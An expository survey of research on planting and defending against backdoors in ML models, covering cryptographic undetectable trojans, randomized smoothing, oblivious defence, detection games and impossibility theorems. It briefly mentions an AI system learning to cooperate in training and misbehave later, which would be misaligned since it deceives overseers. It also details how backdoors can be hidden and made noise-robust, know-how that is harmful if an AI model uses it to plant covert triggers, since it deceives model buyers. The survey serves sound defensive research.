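In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some trojans cannot feasibly be found by examining the network unless standard cryptography is broken. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the seller can later tell any customer how to get a loan approved by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

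The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker adds a signature verifier to the classifier. The verifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the trojaned and original classifiers differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This construction works for any classifier, but someone who reads the weights might notice the verifier.

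The second construction hides the trojan even from a defender who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws them so that, for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. A weighted sum of 0.3 becomes about −0.3, and the label flips. Telling these gᵢ from honest ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems that some encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on. The attacker can run the agreed training procedure on the buyer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers.

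Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this second trojan with two ordinary Python numerical libraries, which shows that an attacker needs no specialist cryptographic software. They found no evidence of a difference between trojaned and clean models in statistical tests of the weights and outputs. These results can't confirm the proof, because a stronger test might have found a difference and they did not reproduce the lattice argument. They did not try smoothing against the trojan.

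The proof of white-box undetectability covers this network and a similar one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, which Goldwasser and colleagues leave as an open question. Where the proof applies, no check of the finished network using clean inputs or noise can reliably detect the backdoor, however well that check detects patches.

The theorems establish less about inputs that carry the trigger. A defender who found the signature verifier inside a classifier could run it on every input and reject those with valid signatures. In the second construction, the attacker always adds the same key to the input, so anyone who saw an input before and after the change could recover the key by subtraction. Counting predictions on live traffic might also reveal the attack if the attacker uses the trigger often enough.

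Retraining has no general guarantee either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes its weights.

### Smoothing with a proof

The 2022 paper also gives a defence that doesn't have to find the trojan. Suppose the network's output h(x) is a number between −1 and 1 whose sign gives the label. As in the TrojanZoo tests, the defender averages over noisy copies of the input,

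h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where t is random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For any two inputs x and x′,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖.

A trigger that moves the input only a short distance can change the averaged output only a little. This inequality is true, although its published proof has a faulty step, and a standard calculation lowers the factor from e√2 (about 3.84) to 0.8. The bound assumes nothing about how the attacker built the network.

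Averaging could still make the network inaccurate, so the second part of the theorem bounds the added error under stronger assumptions. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and clean inputs are spread evenly over some region of d-dimensional space, then averaging raises the mean error by at most 2Lσ√d. Photographs are not spread evenly over such a region, but a defender can measure the loss of accuracy on clean labelled examples. The first inequality holds however large that loss is.

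The guarantee is weak for pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Even with the improved factor, σ must be at least 0.8 times the length of the trigger's change to guarantee that the averaged output moves by no more than 1, which is half its range. If a trigger changes every number by one brightness level out of 255, the change has length √3,072/255, or 0.22, and σ must be about 44 levels. In the ShrinkPad experiments, less than half that much noise ruined an ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures. If a three-by-three patch turns black pixels white, the length is √27, or 5.2, and σ must be about four times the whole range from black to white.

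This helps explain why averaging failed against nearly every attack in those tests. When the noise is mild enough to preserve accuracy, the theorem covers only triggers far smaller than those in TrojanZoo.

Estimating the average also takes many runs of the network. By the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a defender needs about 1,060 runs per input to be within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to be within 0.01.

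An attacker who knows the noise level σ can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how to add an error-correcting code to the signature trojan, so that the signature can still be read after the defender adds noise much smaller than the trigger. If the defender increases σ in response, the classifier may become useless on clean inputs before the trojan stops working.

### Querying far from the suspect input

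Smoothing has another weakness against trojans like PoTrojan. It ensures that an input and a slightly altered copy get nearly the same output, but both outputs can be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker interested in one particular input can make the network wrong on every input near it. Measured accuracy hardly changes, because those inputs are such a small share of the total. Slight noise should keep the original PoTrojan from firing, but it wouldn't stop a trojan trained to fire on the chosen photograph and everything close to it.

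Their alternative is to query the network at points that look random, even though the attacker chose the input. The idea comes from an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. To find 3 + 4, a user can pick a random number, say 5, and ask the program for 3 + 5 and 4 − 5. If the program answers correctly, it returns 8 and 9, then adds them to get 7. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs are faulty.

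The simplest version for trained models covers those that predict a number instead of a label, and assumes that the correct values are close to a linear function of the input. The defender draws two points on a straight line with the suspect input, sampled so that each point on its own looks like a random clean input. For example, if the points lie 2 and 4 units from the suspect input in the same direction, and the model returns 5 and 9, the line through those values gives an estimate of 1 at the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median, so that a few bad answers do no harm.

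The attacker can't spoil enough of these queries without making the model inaccurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender can test for that inaccuracy with little effort. The method needs only black-box access and no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within a given distance of the correct function, the basic theorem requires the model to be 20n times as precise on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the factor is 61,440. A refined version of the theorem reduces the magnification if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious. For polynomials, which allow curved relationships, the magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

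Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to replace a whole model in one case, where the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, all equally likely. Any function of these inputs is a weighted sum of products of entries, such as x₁x₄. The theorem assumes that the true labels are close to a function in which every product has either zero weight or a weight of at least τ. Those products with nonzero weight must then also have noticeable weight in any sufficiently accurate suspect model, whatever else the attacker did to it. The defender finds them by querying the model, then re-estimates their weights from trusted labelled examples. With τ = 0.1, the suspect model's mean squared error must be below about 0.0003. The functions covered include small decision trees, and for some of them the procedure is faster than any known way of learning them from random examples.

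The main assumption in these theorems is about the task rather than the trojan. The true labels must have a known, simple structure, and the inputs must have a known distribution. Labels of photographs are not linear functions of pixels, so no image defence has this guarantee. The 2024 paper also proves that structure in the labels is necessary in general. If the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting the same number of labelled examples, so the defender may as well train a new model.

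The defence guarantees that the answer is nearly the same whether or not the model had a trojan. The answer is also guaranteed to be accurate on average, but it may be wrong for a particular input. This is still an advantage over detection, because the attacker no longer decides which inputs get wrong answers.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Undetectable trojans defeat tests that a buyer runs in advance, but a defender who screens inputs also sees the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when that is enough, using a game:

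1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f, with two labels, from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks an altered classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

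The defender can read the classifier's full description and draw more random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method but must choose the original classifier f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise the attacker could make f behave abnormally at x* and the altered classifier f* behave normally there, and the defender would have no way to tell an altered classifier from an original.

PoTrojan nearly fits this game, because Zou and colleagues picked their trigger photographs at random from a test set. A stop sign with a yellow sticker fits less well, because it is not a typical clean input.

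If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is.

To win, the defender uses the suspect classifier to label a modest number of random inputs and learns a new function from them. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect classifier on the suspect input. Each sample is small enough that it will probably miss all the inputs the attacker changed. The imitation networks in the *REFINE* experiments, most of which lost the trojan, are a rough practical counterpart to these new functions.

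The proof gives a chance of a wrong decision of at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the trojan affects. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a trojan that affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. If the trojan affects one input in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so for them the theorem is useful only when triggers are extremely rare. Rarer triggers improve this bound, even though they cannot be detected by counting predictions.

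Learning the new functions may take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defender can win the game if an efficient algorithm can learn the function class from random examples. The reverse doesn't hold, because some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

A defender can detect some trojans in decision trees with guaranteed low error rates. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, each further question halves the share of inputs that reach a leaf, so when a trojan affects very few inputs, those inputs usually end at a deep leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the trojan affects at most one input in a trillion. A defender who rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more will wrongly reject fewer than 0.1% of clean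 inputs and miss the trigger less than 0.1% of the time. This check requires running the tree only once.

The tree defence examines how the classifier reached its answer, much as TED++ does with activations. But checking each part of a classifier separately can miss rare behaviour. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula and an altered version that disagree on exactly one input. In the altered version, every logic gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that looked for rare combinations at individual gates would find none, unless it first rewrote the formula in a simpler form.

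For classes as broad as all logic circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can detect trojans noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits gate by gate, so no efficient detector can work for every neural network.

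This also limits pre-processing. A purifier that reliably restored the original classifier's label would also be a detector, because the defender could compare the label before and after purification. The 2024 removal theorems avoid this obstacle by assuming a simple task and guaranteeing only average accuracy.

The impossibility proof uses functions whose outputs look random, unlike the labels of photographs. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but a malicious seller doesn't have to use ordinary training. They are mainly concerned with a different danger, an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate in training and misbehave later. In that case nobody chooses the trigger at random, but the defender may have records of the whole training process, which could make detection easier.

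### Detectors that assume nothing about the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography or computing time. In its set-up, an attacker may replace some of a network's training examples with examples from another distribution. A detector receives the trained network and some clean examples, and must decide whether this happened. It must keep its error rate below a fixed level for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions that differ by at least a set amount.

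If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee better results than guessing. If it is finite, a guarantee requires an enormous training set. When the clean and backdoor distributions overlap very little, a detector needs at least 10^942 training examples to guarantee an error rate of 10% on images the size of MNIST digits, and at least 10^3,697 for CIFAR-10. These figures apply even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

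Suppose every possible arrangement of pixels is equally likely in clean data, and an attacker secretly lists one in a thousand of them and draws all the backdoored examples from that list. Each backdoored example could also appear in clean data. Without the list, a detector can only check whether arrangements repeat more often than expected in clean data, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the length of the list.

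The case also shows why the figures are misleading as a forecast for real pictures. Nearly all arrangements of pixels look like television static, and no camera produces all arrangements with equal probability. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every kind of data and attack, but not a reliable detector of stickers on photographs of road signs. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific settings.

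The result extends to detectors that flag individual inputs. The same enormous minimums apply if half the cases pair a clean network with a clean input and half pair a trojaned network with a triggered input. An input detector presented as working against any trigger must therefore depend on some assumption, stated or not, about the data or the attacker.

Detection becomes possible when the number of distinct possible examples is small enough. If there are only 100, a tenth of the training set is backdoored and the clean and backdoored distributions barely overlap, the paper's formula guarantees an error rate of about 10% with 3.8 million training examples. This again assumes a detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution. Narrowing the range of possible attacks also helps. If the range is narrow enough for a detector to learn from clean examples what counts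 as foreign data, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the exact distribution of the attacker's examples.

The theorem does not apply to smoothing, which does not involve detecting whether an attack took place. Smoothing's guarantee requires no assumptions about how the attacker built the network, but it does require a limit on the size of the trigger.
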